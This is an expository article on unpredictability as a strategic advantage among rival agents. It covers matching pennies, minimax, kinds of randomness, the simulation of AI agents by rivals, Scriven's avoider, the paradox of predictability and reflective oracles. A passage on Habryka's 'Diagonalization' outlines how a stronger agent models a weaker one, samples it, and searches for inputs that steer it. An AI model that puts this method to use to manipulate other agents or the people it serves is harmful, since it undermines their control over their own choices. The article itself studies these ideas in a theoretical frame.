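# Unpredictability as a strategic advantage among rival AI agents

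## What it means for an agent to be unpredictable

An agent is unpredictable to a rival when the rival cannot work out in advance what the agent will do. This can matter a great deal in a contest, because a rival who foresees an action can prepare the most damaging reply. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has covered unpredictability since the 1920s, and its standard example is a coin game.

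In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny at the same time. Alice takes Bob's penny if the sides match, and Bob takes hers if they differ. The table shows each player's gain or loss in pennies, with Alice's first.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Alice shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Neither side of the coin is better in itself, so winning depends on guessing what the opponent will show. If Alice can always tell what Bob is about to show, she can show the same side and take his penny every round. Alice is then a modeller, an agent that builds a model of another agent to predict it and choose a reply, and Bob is the modelled agent.

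### The basic terms

A pure strategy fixes one action for each situation, such as "always heads" or "heads on odd rounds and tails on even ones". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the player draws one from it when acting. A best response is the action that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

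No pair of pure strategies is stable in this game. Whichever side Bob shows, Alice's best response wins his penny. Bob would then do better by switching sides, which would give Alice a reason to switch too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose at random and show heads half the time.

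Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, calculate how much a biased player can lose. If a player shows heads with probability *p*, an opponent who knows *p* can pick the side that wins more often and gain an average of |2*p* − 1| pennies a round. The gain is a fifth of a penny at *p* = 0.6 and a whole penny at *p* = 1. At *p* = ½, it is zero whichever side the opponent picks. This gain is the player's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn by best-responding to the player's actual strategy than the opponent would earn at equilibrium.

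Rock-paper-scissors works the same way with three actions, and in equilibrium each player throws each one a third of the time. If a player throws rock four times in ten and the other two three times each, the best response is to throw paper every time, which wins four rounds in ten, loses three, and earns an average of a tenth of the stake per round. But always throwing paper is itself a pure strategy, and the biased player, on noticing it, can switch to scissors and win every time. A player who exploits a pattern in an opponent's play therefore becomes easier to predict. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* gives a similar wartime case. After Polish and British cryptanalysts broke the German Enigma code, the Allies could not freely act on what they decoded, because doing so might have shown the Germans that the code was broken and led them to switch to a better one.

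A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin can expect neither to win nor to lose. If Alice will toss her coin whatever Bob does, Bob doesn't need to randomise, because he can show heads every time and still expect to lose nothing. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that a player has an incentive to randomise only if the opponent looks for patterns, or might start to.

### The minimax theorem

A player's security value, which some textbooks call the safety value, is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. With pure strategies alone, Alice's security value in matching pennies is −1, because the opponent has a reply that beats either side she picks. If she can choose her side by flipping a fair coin, it is 0.

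John von Neumann, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper whose title means "On the theory of parlour games", proved the general result. In any zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions, the most that one player can guarantee herself by mixing is equal to the lowest figure to which the other player can hold her by mixing. In symbols:

$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\; x^{T}Ay \;=\; V \;=\; \min_{y}\,\max_{x}\; x^{T}Ay$$

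Here *A* is the table of the first player's payoffs, *x* and *y* are the two players' mixed strategies, *xᵀAy* is the first player's expected payoff, and *V* is the value of the game. On the left, the first player commits to her probabilities, and the second player, knowing them, picks the reply that is worst for her. On the right, he commits first and she replies. Since the two sides are equal, a player who mixes correctly loses nothing by announcing her probabilities, as long as she keeps the action she draws from them secret.

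A small betting game from *Game Theory, Alive* shows how randomizing can close the gap between what each player can guarantee. Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. Without randomness, Chooser can guarantee herself nothing, because either hand may be empty, while Hider can limit his loss to one coin by always using the left. If Hider instead uses the left hand with probability 2/3, Chooser expects 2/3 of a coin from either hand (two chances in three of one coin from the left, or one chance in three of two coins from the right), even if she knows his odds. If Chooser picks left with probability 2/3, she expects 2/3 of a coin wherever Hider puts the money. The value of the game is therefore 2/3 of a coin. Neither player chooses between the hands with equal probability, because the best probabilities depend on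 the stakes.

Unpredictability has no value in some zero-sum games. In tic-tac-toe, best play by both sides leads to a draw, and a player with a fixed plan that guarantees at least a draw can reveal it to the opponent before the game without losing that guarantee. Von Neumann's equation holds there too, with both sides using pure strategies.

More randomness also does not always mean more safety. In another of the textbook's games, a submarine lies across two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber who cannot see it drops one bomb on one square. The submarine has twelve possible positions. If it chooses among all twelve with equal probability, the bomber should aim for the centre square, which four of the positions cover, and will hit one time in three. If the submarine instead chooses equally among the eight positions that avoid the centre, the bomber can do no better than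 one in four, which is the value of the game. Surprise is measured in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to what then happened. An observer who expects heads with probability ½ and sees heads receives one bit. Learning the submarine's position gives the bomber an average of about 3.6 bits under the first strategy and only 3 under the second, even though the second is safer for the submarine. Surprise is therefore an imperfect guide to how much a rival can gain from a prediction, which is what matters in a contest.

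### Four things "unpredictable" can mean

So far, an "unpredictable" player has meant one who chooses by tossing a coin. People use the word for at least four conditions, which differ in what the modeller lacks.

*Fresh randomness* means that Bob chooses by a coin toss at the moment of play, out of Alice's sight. Even if she knows his habits, his aims, his program and the exact odds, she will still guess wrong in half of the rounds. Only the result of the toss has to stay secret, and Alice can't steal it in advance because it doesn't exist until Bob tosses the coin.

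Suppose instead that Bob tossed his coins last week and wrote the results in a notebook. They work as well as live tosses until Alice reads them, after which she wins every remaining round. This is unpredictability by *secret*, which depends on the modeller lacking a piece of information that already exists. In a program, the secret is often a seed, a short string from which the program computes a much longer sequence of random-looking choices. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) observe in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that equilibrium play over *n* rounds takes *n* random bits. A program that uses a seed needs only enough random bits for the seed itself.

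An agent can also be unpredictable without randomizing if it acts on a fact its rival doesn't know. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium can arise among players who each follow a pure strategy, provided that each player's payoffs differ slightly from those in the table and only that player knows the difference. Bob may have a small private reason to prefer heads today. He chooses heads for that reason, but Alice cannot see it, so his choice looks random to her.

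Behaviour may also be unpredictable because it *takes too much computation to predict*. Alice has Bob's program and all its inputs, but the program takes an hour to run on her machine and the round lasts a minute. With more time or a faster machine, she could predict what Bob will do, so this kind of unpredictability always depends on who is modelling the agent, and it may not last.

A modeller who has only the record of past moves can also mistake a simple rule for chance. Suppose Bob alternates between heads (0) and tails (1). If Alice counts single moves, she finds half of each, as she would expect from a fair coin, but counting pairs would reveal the pattern. The probability of the sequence doesn't help her, because any given sequence of forty moves has one chance in 2⁴⁰ under a fair coin. Pavlovic and colleagues then have Bob play the whole numbers in binary, one after another (0, 1,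 10, 11, 100 and so on). A one-line program can print this sequence, yet if he goes on long enough, blocks of every length turn up as often as a fair coin would produce them. To predict him, Alice has to search for a rule that describes his moves more briefly than a list of them would, and Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that recognising an opponent's moves as non-random can be arbitrarily hard. Bob's unpredictability depends partly on secrecy, since Alice could predict every move if he told her the rule. Because the rule is short, a modeller with enough computing power could also find it by search.

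*Erratic behaviour* is the weakest of the four. An agent can do what nobody expected without using randomness, a secret or a complicated program. If Bob, after a long record of even play, shows heads twenty times running, he will surprise Alice for the first several rounds and then start losing to her, because his exploitability has gone from zero to a full penny. Alice's model of him was only out of date, and she can correct it by watching his moves. Erratic behaviour can work once, when the opponent has already committed to a reply that suits the old pattern. It can also be a plain mistake, as when a tic-tac-toe player unexpectedly leaves a winning square open and loses.

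### Why the question is sharper for AI agents

A player can sometimes copy an AI opponent and run the copy through a match in advance, which is impossible with a human opponent. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that source code determines what an AI agent does, so a rival may be able to predict the agent reliably, either by analysing the code or by running a copy in a simulated environment. The paper attaches a cost to this prediction. An owner whose interests are opposed to the rival's will try to raise that cost by sharing no details or deliberately obscuring the design, whereas an owner who wants the rival's trust may make the agent easier to understand or even cover part of the cost.

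Being able to test a program repeatedly matters about as much as being able to copy it. A person who plays a thousand rounds of matching pennies against a researcher gets tired, grows suspicious and changes tactics, but a copy of a program can start each round from the same state with no memory of the last one. If the program tosses a biased coin, a rival can use a thousand such runs to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points, and the agent that later plays the real match will have learned nothing from the tests. If the same program runs in many places, what a rival learns about one copy may apply to all of them.

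The four kinds of unpredictability differ greatly in how well they withstand this treatment. A seed stored in the code is copied with it, so the copy makes the same "random" choices as the original. Lengthy computation gives little protection against a rival with equal hardware and an early start, since the rival can run the program without understanding it. Erratic habits become statistically predictable after enough trials. Fresh randomness still works, as long as the agent draws it from a source that the rival can neither copy nor observe. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using an internal random number generator. A rival gains nothing from learning that the robot plays each move with probability one third, but a rival who can predict the generator wins every time.

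In practice the rival is usually in a worse position than this. It may be able to query the agent but not see its code, and the agent's behavior in the real contest will also depend on information it receives only then, which the rival has to guess when testing beforehand. But an owner who relies on the rival not having the code or that information is again relying on secrets, and has to keep them.

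Several questions remain. Can a fully modelled agent, one whose modeller knows everything that determines its behaviour except any fresh random draw, still defy or surprise that modeller? What is a hidden draw worth, and how much randomness and computation does an agent need to stay unpredictable to a stronger predictor? Do many independent agents have an edge over one unified optimiser, a single decision-maker with one goal that chooses the actions of every body or copy it controls? How well do today's AI agents randomise? And since Alice and Bob sometimes want the same thing, when does a rival do better by being predictable?

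## Can a fully modelled agent defy its modeller, or be surprised by it?

Suppose Alice has Bob's program and memory and knows every input he will receive, and Bob has no source of randomness. It seems that she must win every round of matching pennies, unless Bob can work out which side she expects and show the other. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether he can always do this. The reverse case, in which Alice uses her knowledge of Bob to do something he doesn't expect, is simpler and has an exact answer.

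### Scriven's argument

The argument that Bob can escape comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) begins with predictions that fail because people hear them, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. The modeller doesn't have to announce anything for this to happen. When an insurer turns down a driver because of his bad record, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. Scriven then supposes that Alice gives nothing away. Bob only suspects that she has made a prediction, and he reconstructs it from what he knows she knows about him.

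Bob is then an avoider, an agent whose main aim is to make any prediction of its choice false. Scriven's own word is "contrapredictive". He sets three conditions:

1. Bob chooses rationally among *n* options, where *n* is at least two, and he is able to take any of them.
2. Being unpredicted matters more to Bob than which option he takes. If *u* is the extra value of taking an option Alice has not predicted, then *u* is larger than the difference in value between his best option and his worst.
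3. Bob knows all the information that Alice uses, including any general laws of behaviour, and he can work out what it implies about his choice before he has to make it.

Now suppose Alice deduces from her information that Bob will choose a certain option, and that she is right. Bob has the same information and enough time to make the same deduction, so he knows what she predicts. By the second condition, any other option is now better for him, so he takes another one. The prediction is therefore false, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concludes that Alice's information either contains an error or implies no prediction at all. On his account, she therefore cannot deduce a true prediction even if she keeps it secret.

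Scriven compares this strategy with choosing at random. An avoider who picks at random among *n* options will match Alice's prediction with probability 1/*n*, and so gains *u* with probability 1 − 1/*n*. An avoider who duplicates the prediction and defies it gains *u* every time. The difference is

$$\Delta u \;=\; u - u\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) \;=\; \frac{u}{n}$$

If *u* is worth 12 points, duplicating Alice's prediction is worth 6 points more to Bob than randomising when there are two options, but only 1 point more when there are twelve. Bob has to weigh this gain against the risk of misjudging what Alice knows. Overestimating her is also risky, because he may avoid an option she didn't predict and choose the one she did.

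An avoider can also gain by adding options. In Scriven's Cold War example, an attacker chooses between two cities, and the defender has a 75 per cent chance of stopping the attack if all its antimissile missiles are at the right one. Since the defender has to guess which city that is, its overall chance is 37.5 per cent. If the attacker adds three more cities, the chance falls to 15 per cent. The number of options also limits how many modellers Bob can be sure of defying at once. If one modeller predicts heads and another predicts tails, one of them must be right. With *n* options, he can be sure of defying at most *n* − 1 modellers.

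One objection is that if Alice knew everything about Bob, he would have to do what she predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone with no special knowledge guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing predictor would have made. The experiment shows that a person can act against a prediction he hears, but not that he can always work out a prediction nobody tells him, which is the point Scriven's critics attacked.

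### The hidden premise

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, object that Scriven overlooks how much calculation the two sides need. Alice's failure to predict Bob shows that he is unpredictable in principle only if she has perfect knowledge, perfect reliability and enough calculation to finish. If she lacks any of these, she is just not good enough to predict this particular Bob. Bob needs the same things to duplicate her prediction. Both can have perfect knowledge and make no mistakes, but the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, because Alice has to predict the result of Bob's calculation and Bob has to duplicate hers.

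Scriven takes it for granted that some pair of amounts would let both of them finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. If Alice can do *a* steps of calculation and Bob can do *b*, and if *N*<sub>A</sub>(*b*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*a*) are the numbers of steps each needs against the other, the premise is that there are some *a* and *b* for which

$$a \ge N_A(b) \quad\text{and}\quad b \ge N_B(a)$$

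Alice and Bob cannot both predict each other by following the other's calculation if doing so takes one step more than the calculation itself. If Alice's calculation takes *a* steps and Bob's takes *b*, Alice needs *a* to be at least *b* + 1 and Bob needs *b* to be at least *a* + 1, which is impossible. If Bob can do a million steps and Alice two million, she finishes and he doesn't. He then does whatever his program does when time runs out, which she has also predicted. If Bob can do three million steps instead, Alice runs out of time and has to guess.

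Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the premise that both sides could finish, and they reject it because Scriven's conclusion follows from it. If the premise were true, a modeller with perfect knowledge who made no mistakes would arrive at a false prediction. They therefore read Scriven's proof as a *reductio ad absurdum* of its hidden premise. They compare the situation to an arms race in which the weapons each country thinks it needs depend on what the other has, so there may be no pair of levels that satisfies both.

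Lewis and Richardson's reply differs from the more common one, which is that Alice should work out her prediction and then reverse it, since she knows Bob will do the opposite. They agree with Scriven that this fails, because however often Alice reverses her prediction, Bob duplicates and defies whichever one she ends with.

They also explain why the premise is easy to accept by mistake. "Both can do enough calculation" may mean that for any given Bob there could be an Alice who finishes, and for any given Alice there could be a Bob who finishes. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a single Alice and a single Bob could each do enough against the other.

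One might rescue Scriven's argument by putting no limit on Bob's calculation. He could then delay his choice until he had either duplicated Alice's prediction or discovered that she would never finish, so no finite amount of calculation would be enough for her. Lewis and Richardson answer that if Bob can be unlimited, so can Alice, and then neither stops until finished. If one of them did finish, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both calculate forever. An unlimited avoider would therefore have to be capable of endless calculation, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle. Endless calculation would also be useless in a contest, because Bob would never show his coin.

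Lewis and Richardson do accept a weaker result, that for every possible modeller there is some possible avoider whom that modeller can't predict. It doesn't follow that there is a single avoider whom no possible modeller could predict, as Scriven wanted, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. Scriven compared his result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which every consistent formal system of a certain kind contains a statement it can't prove. The comparison fits the weaker result better, since a stronger system of the same kind can prove that statement but contains another it can't prove.

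*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves a similar result for devices that infer facts about the world. For every such device there is a function it can't infer, even if the universe has finitely many possible states and the device can compute things no ordinary computer can. But a second device may be able to infer that function.

For rivals, then, much depends on who can compute more. One argument against prediction comes from complexity theory's time hierarchy theorem, by which some problems that a computer can solve in a given time have no substantially faster solution. Predicting an agent may therefore take about as much computation as the agent itself uses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Alice can still predict Bob if she has a little more computing power than he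 does.

### The likeness to the halting problem

Scriven's argument has the same structure as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Dorst sets out the parallel in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. Suppose somebody claims that a program, H, can always decide this correctly. One can then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own description and does the opposite of what H predicts. D loops for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever, so H is wrong about D in both cases.

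In this comparison, H is the modeller and D is the avoider. D contains a copy of H, so it always has enough computation to duplicate H's prediction. It needs only a few more steps than H does.

The argument also works against a modeller with a time limit. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), a preprint, constructs an experiment to defeat any deterministic predictor that is certain to finish within a stated time. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, takes the first bit of the forecast, and sets a switch so that the first bit of the result is the opposite. The experiment can contain its own description because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own code. *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*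 (2026), another preprint, uses the same theorem to prove that no computable procedure supplies a correct predictor for every program in the class the paper considers.

Neither result gives Bob a defence against every Alice. The experiment in the first preprint works against the one predictor it contains, and it must run for at least as long as that predictor. A different predictor with a longer time limit could simulate the whole experiment and get the answer right. Turing's proof also still allows many particular predictions, because we can often prove that a given program will or won't stop. Alice doesn't need a method that works for every program if Bob is the only one she is playing against.

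### The paradox of predictability

If Alice has to tell Bob her prediction, it no longer matters who can calculate more. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a modeller who writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time, and an avoider who reads the slip and then chooses 0 or 1. With Alice as the modeller and Bob as the avoider, Bob always chooses the number Alice didn't write, so her prediction is always wrong.

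Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because it arises even in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one time fixes everything later. Alice may know that state and the laws of nature exactly and still fail to predict Bob, who doesn't need intelligence or free will to defeat her. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses the example of a box with a red light and a green light that flashes whichever colour the prediction did not name. Ismael points out that extra time and computing power don't help the modeller as long as it has to feed its prediction into the box before the box acts.

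Rummens and Cuypers say the paradox arises because Alice's prediction is a physical event with effects of its own. Suppose that Alice's program writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions have no effect on it, can work out that Alice will write 0 and that Bob will then choose 1. Alice can work this out too, but if she writes 1, Bob will choose 0. Rummens and Cuypers therefore reject Scriven's claim that the information implies no true prediction, and argue that it implies one that Alice would make false by writing it down.

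A prediction can influence what it predicts and still come true. If Bob's action depends on Alice's prediction by some rule *f*, she is right if she can find a prediction *P* for which *P* = *f*(*P*). With two options there are four rules: Bob always chooses 0, always chooses 1, copies the prediction, or reverses it. Only reversing leaves her without a correct prediction, so it is the exception here, although Rummens and Cuypers expect such equations to have no solution in general and treat copying as an exception.

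In a contest, Alice usually has no reason to reveal her prediction. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that the modeller can hold a correct prediction in its memory, and that the prediction fails only if the modeller reveals it. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob show their coins at the same moment, so he has no chance to react. In other contests, acting on a secret prediction can give it away, as Rummens warns. A general who moves troops to meet an expected attack may show the attacker what he expects. Scriven advises a modeller with covert knowledge to hold it back until it can bring a very large gain.

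Researchers still disagree about where the paradox comes from. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes and defends a 2021 paper in which the philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the modeller reveals its prediction, or even whether the modeller is part of the universe. If Bob can run the algorithm that produces the prediction, he can defy the prediction, and any modeller that uses the same algorithm will fail. Rummens replies that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but relies on rather artificial conditions, and that in other examples of the paradox it is possible to calculate what will happen. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox has any implication for the predictability of deterministic systems.

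This dispute is mostly about determinism and free will, and rivals can ignore much of it. On either account, Bob can defy Alice's prediction only if he knows it before he acts, either by learning it or by running her method himself. If she keeps it secret and he lacks the computing power to reproduce it in time, he cannot defy it, and he will do what she predicts unless he uses a fresh random draw. The result is less clear when both players try to predict each other.

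### How much a modeller can surprise the agent it models

Now let Bob do the forecasting. Alice has *n* possible actions, and Bob gives them probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *q*<sub>*n*</sub>. Because she has a full model of him, Alice knows these numbers before she acts. They add up to 1, so they can't all be greater than 1/*n*. If Alice takes the action to which Bob gave the lowest probability, *q*<sub>min</sub>, his surprise in bits is

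$$-\log_2 q_{\min} \;\ge\; \log_2 n$$

She can therefore always surprise him by at least one bit when she has two actions, two bits when she has four, and three bits when she has eight.

Bob can hold her to exactly this amount by giving every action the same probability. His surprise is then log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits whatever she does. Any other forecast gives at least one action a probability below 1/*n*, and she can surprise him more by choosing it. With four actions, a forecast of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 lets her cause 3.3 bits of surprise, compared with 2 under an even forecast. If Bob gives an action zero probability and she takes it, his surprise is infinite.

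Knowing exactly what Alice is doing doesn't help Bob, because when he raises the probability of the action he now expects from her, he has to lower the probability of another action. Picking his forecast at random from several doesn't help either, even if Alice can't see which one he has drawn. Averaged over his possible forecasts, some action still has a probability of 1/*n* or less. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, Bob's average surprise at that action is at least as great as the surprise he would get from its average probability, which is at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits.

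Alice is now the avoider, and she knows the prediction because a full model includes it. The derivation assumes that all *n* actions are open to her and that she cares only about surprising Bob. If most of those actions would lose her the game, she may have to give up a lot to surprise him, and he can reasonably treat them as unlikely.

A surprised agent hasn't necessarily come to any harm. Scriven discusses a host who tells a guest that he will give him a party the following evening, and that the guest won't be able to predict it. The guest reasons that the announcement has made the party predictable, so an unpredictable party is impossible and there will be none. The host then gives the party, which surprises the guest just as promised and does him no harm. In matching pennies, Bob's surprise and his losses can vary separately:

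| Bob's forecast that Alice will show heads | What Bob shows | What Alice shows | Bob's surprise per round | Bob's average result per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The result of a hidden coin toss | Either side | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 | Tails | Tails | 3.3 bits | −1 penny |
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 0 bits | −1 penny |

In the last row, Bob's program always shows heads and he knows that Alice knows it, so he foresees every loss but can't prevent it. In the first row, he can't tell what she will show, but she can't take advantage of this because she doesn't know what he will show either.

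### A modeller that can choose what its rival sees

If Alice has a full model of Bob and controls some of the information that reaches him, she can look for information that will make him act as she wants. Oliver Habryka (2025) gives a rough account of this in *Diagonalization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, where he imagines a stronger agent that can easily predict everything a weaker one will do, including how it will react to attempts to predict it. Habryka says the stronger agent "contains" the weaker one and can treat it like any other part of the environment. The stronger agent tries out its possible actions on its model of the weaker one, sees what response each would bring, and takes the action with the best result.

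In practice the stronger agent has to do three things:

1. Gather information about how the weaker agent works and build a model of it.
2. Sample the model, which means running it repeatedly to see how the agent behaves.
3. Search for inputs that reliably make the model do what the stronger agent wants.

Habryka uses these steps to explain advice from his earlier essay, *Paranoia* (2025), for people facing opponents more capable than themselves. They can shut out information that an opponent might control, which makes it harder for the opponent to find useful inputs. American courts do this when they keep some evidence from juries to protect jurors from being tricked. People can also remove hostile agents from their surroundings, which makes it harder for those agents to gather information. Finally, they can act unpredictably, so that an opponent needs many more samples to learn how they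 behave.

*Paranoia* argues for being unpredictable on the grounds that if you can't predict what you will do tomorrow, your opponents probably can't either. That may often be true of people, but it is a poor guide when the opponent has a complete model of you. Bob may be unable to predict his own choice even though Alice, who has a copy of his program and a faster computer, already knows it.

A commenter on *Diagonalization* objected that its advice confused erratic behaviour, which means doing something because the opponent doesn't expect it, with maximin, which means choosing the strategy with the best worst-case result. Maximin often involves randomising, provided that the agent has a hidden source of randomness. Erratic behaviour can work when the opponent's model is incomplete and the agent still has a chance of outwitting the opponent. If the model is complete, the opponent has already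 predicted the erratic act and may have been trying to cause it. The commenter points out that a hacker often succeeds by pushing a computer system into a strange state its designers never planned for, and that a confidence trickster gets an employee to break the usual rules. A fully modelled agent does better to stick to established procedure and keep its range of actions small, so that the opponent has fewer to choose from. Habryka accepted the distinction and the warning about erratic behaviour. His essay had already recommended that a fully modelled agent assume the opponent will make the best possible reply.

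Suppose Bob is playing rock-paper-scissors and usually throws rock, but switches to scissors whenever he thinks his opponent expects rock. A rival who has only counted his past throws will play paper and lose when he switches. Alice, who has his whole program, can let him see that she expects rock, then throw rock herself once he has chosen scissors. If Bob instead rolls a hidden die that gives each throw a one-third chance, Alice can expect to win no more often than she loses, even if she knows his method completely.

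A random strategy protects Bob only if he chooses the right odds. The submarine that used all twelve positions was harder to predict than the one that avoided the centre, but the bomber hit it more often. Bob also has to keep the draw hidden. If Alice can read the seed of his random number generator, his best option is the pure strategy with the best worst case, and in matching pennies he then loses a penny a round.

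## What happens when two agents model each other

Suppose that Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors and that neither can choose at random. Each has a full model of the other, so each should predict the other's throw perfectly. Alice predicts that Bob will throw rock, so she throws paper. Bob predicts her paper and throws scissors. Alice's prediction was therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that she predicts him perfectly.

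*Diagonalization* uses this example to show that two players can't both predict each other perfectly and both act on their predictions. If both predictions were right and both players made the best reply, Alice's and Bob's throws would each beat the other, which is impossible. The two throws would also form a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and rock-paper-scissors doesn't have one. Tic-tac-toe does, so two perfect players can foresee each other's moves there without contradiction.

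We can't tell from the contradiction which assumption fails. One player may run out of time, as in Lewis and Richardson's account, or predict wrongly. But the players may also have a source of randomness and predict only the odds of each other's choices, in which case both can be right.

### Why mutual modelling need not go on for ever

The obvious way for Alice to predict Bob is to run his program. But if his program runs hers, her copy of Bob runs a copy of Alice, which runs another copy of Bob, and so on without end, so neither player ever makes a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what the opponent thinks Vizzini thinks.

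Extra computing power doesn't end the loop of two players predicting each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with this device could predict ordinary programs, but could not always predict another player who also has one.

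The loop arises because each program runs the other, but programs can refer to each other without doing that. A commenter on *Diagonalization* describes a Python program that prints a Java program, which prints the original Python program. Neither is bigger than the other, and both finish. A player can also reason about a program without running it. Suppose Alice and Bob want to show the same side of a penny, and both use the same program, which shows heads if the other player's code is identical to its own and tails otherwise. Each program only has to compare two texts, and anyone who reads them can see that both players will show heads.

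The commenter concludes that a contradiction arises only when one agent acts against the other's prediction. Bob does this in matching pennies, so two deterministic players can't avoid the contradiction by reasoning more cleverly.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues describe another imaginary device, which lets two players reason about each other without contradiction as long as they ask only about probabilities. They call it a reflective oracle. Each question to it names a program *M* and a number *p*, and asks whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*. *M* may toss coins, and it may put questions to the same oracle, so the oracle's answers have to agree with the behaviour they help to cause. Three rules define a correct answer:

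- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the answer is always yes.
- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, either answer is correct, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

A program designed to contradict the oracle shows why the third rule is needed. The program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is below ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires *q* to be 1. If *q* is above ½, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, and the second rule requires *q* to be 0. Only *q* = ½ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and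 the third rule permits the oracle to answer at random.

This handles one awkward program, but a reflective oracle has to be consistent about all programs at once. To prove that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider lists that give the probability of a yes to every question and the probability that each program outputs 1. Most such lists are inconsistent. They revise a list by changing each answer to fit the three rules, and each program's output to fit what its next step would do given the listed answers. A list that can stay the same under this revision describes a reflective oracle.

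A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, provided that any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted and that the permitted revisions don't jump as the list changes. The third rule ensures that both conditions hold. Without it, the answer would have to jump from no to yes as a program's probability passed *p*, and no list would work for the contradicting program. Kakutani's theorem is also a standard way to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Conversely, for suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues can build a game whose equilibria supply consistent answers.

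An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let *U*<sub>0</sub> and *U*<sub>1</sub> be the expected payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a world that may contain other agents of the same kind. The agent writes down a small program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

$$P(E=1) \;=\; \frac{U_1 - U_0 + 1}{2}$$

This is greater than ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is greater than ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The agent asks only this one question and never runs *E*, so there is no loop. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent loses nothing by following the answer.

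In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that Alice and Bob show heads. Alice wins with heads if Bob shows heads, so *U*<sub>1</sub> is *b* and *U*<sub>0</sub> is 1 − *b*, and her program *E* outputs 1 with probability *b*. Bob wins with heads if Alice shows tails, so his program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. The oracle's rules then have these consequences:

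| If | then |
|---|---|
| *b* > ½ | Alice shows heads for certain (*a* = 1) |
| *b* < ½ | Alice shows tails for certain (*a* = 0) |
| *a* > ½ | Bob shows tails for certain (*b* = 0) |
| *a* < ½ | Bob shows heads for certain (*b* = 1) |

If *b* were above ½, *a* would be 1, and then *b* would have to be 0. If *b* were below ½, *a* would be 0, and then *b* would have to be 1. So *b* must be ½, and the same reasoning shows that *a* must be ½. Both players in effect toss a fair coin, although the randomness comes from the oracle's answers and neither program contains an instruction to randomize.

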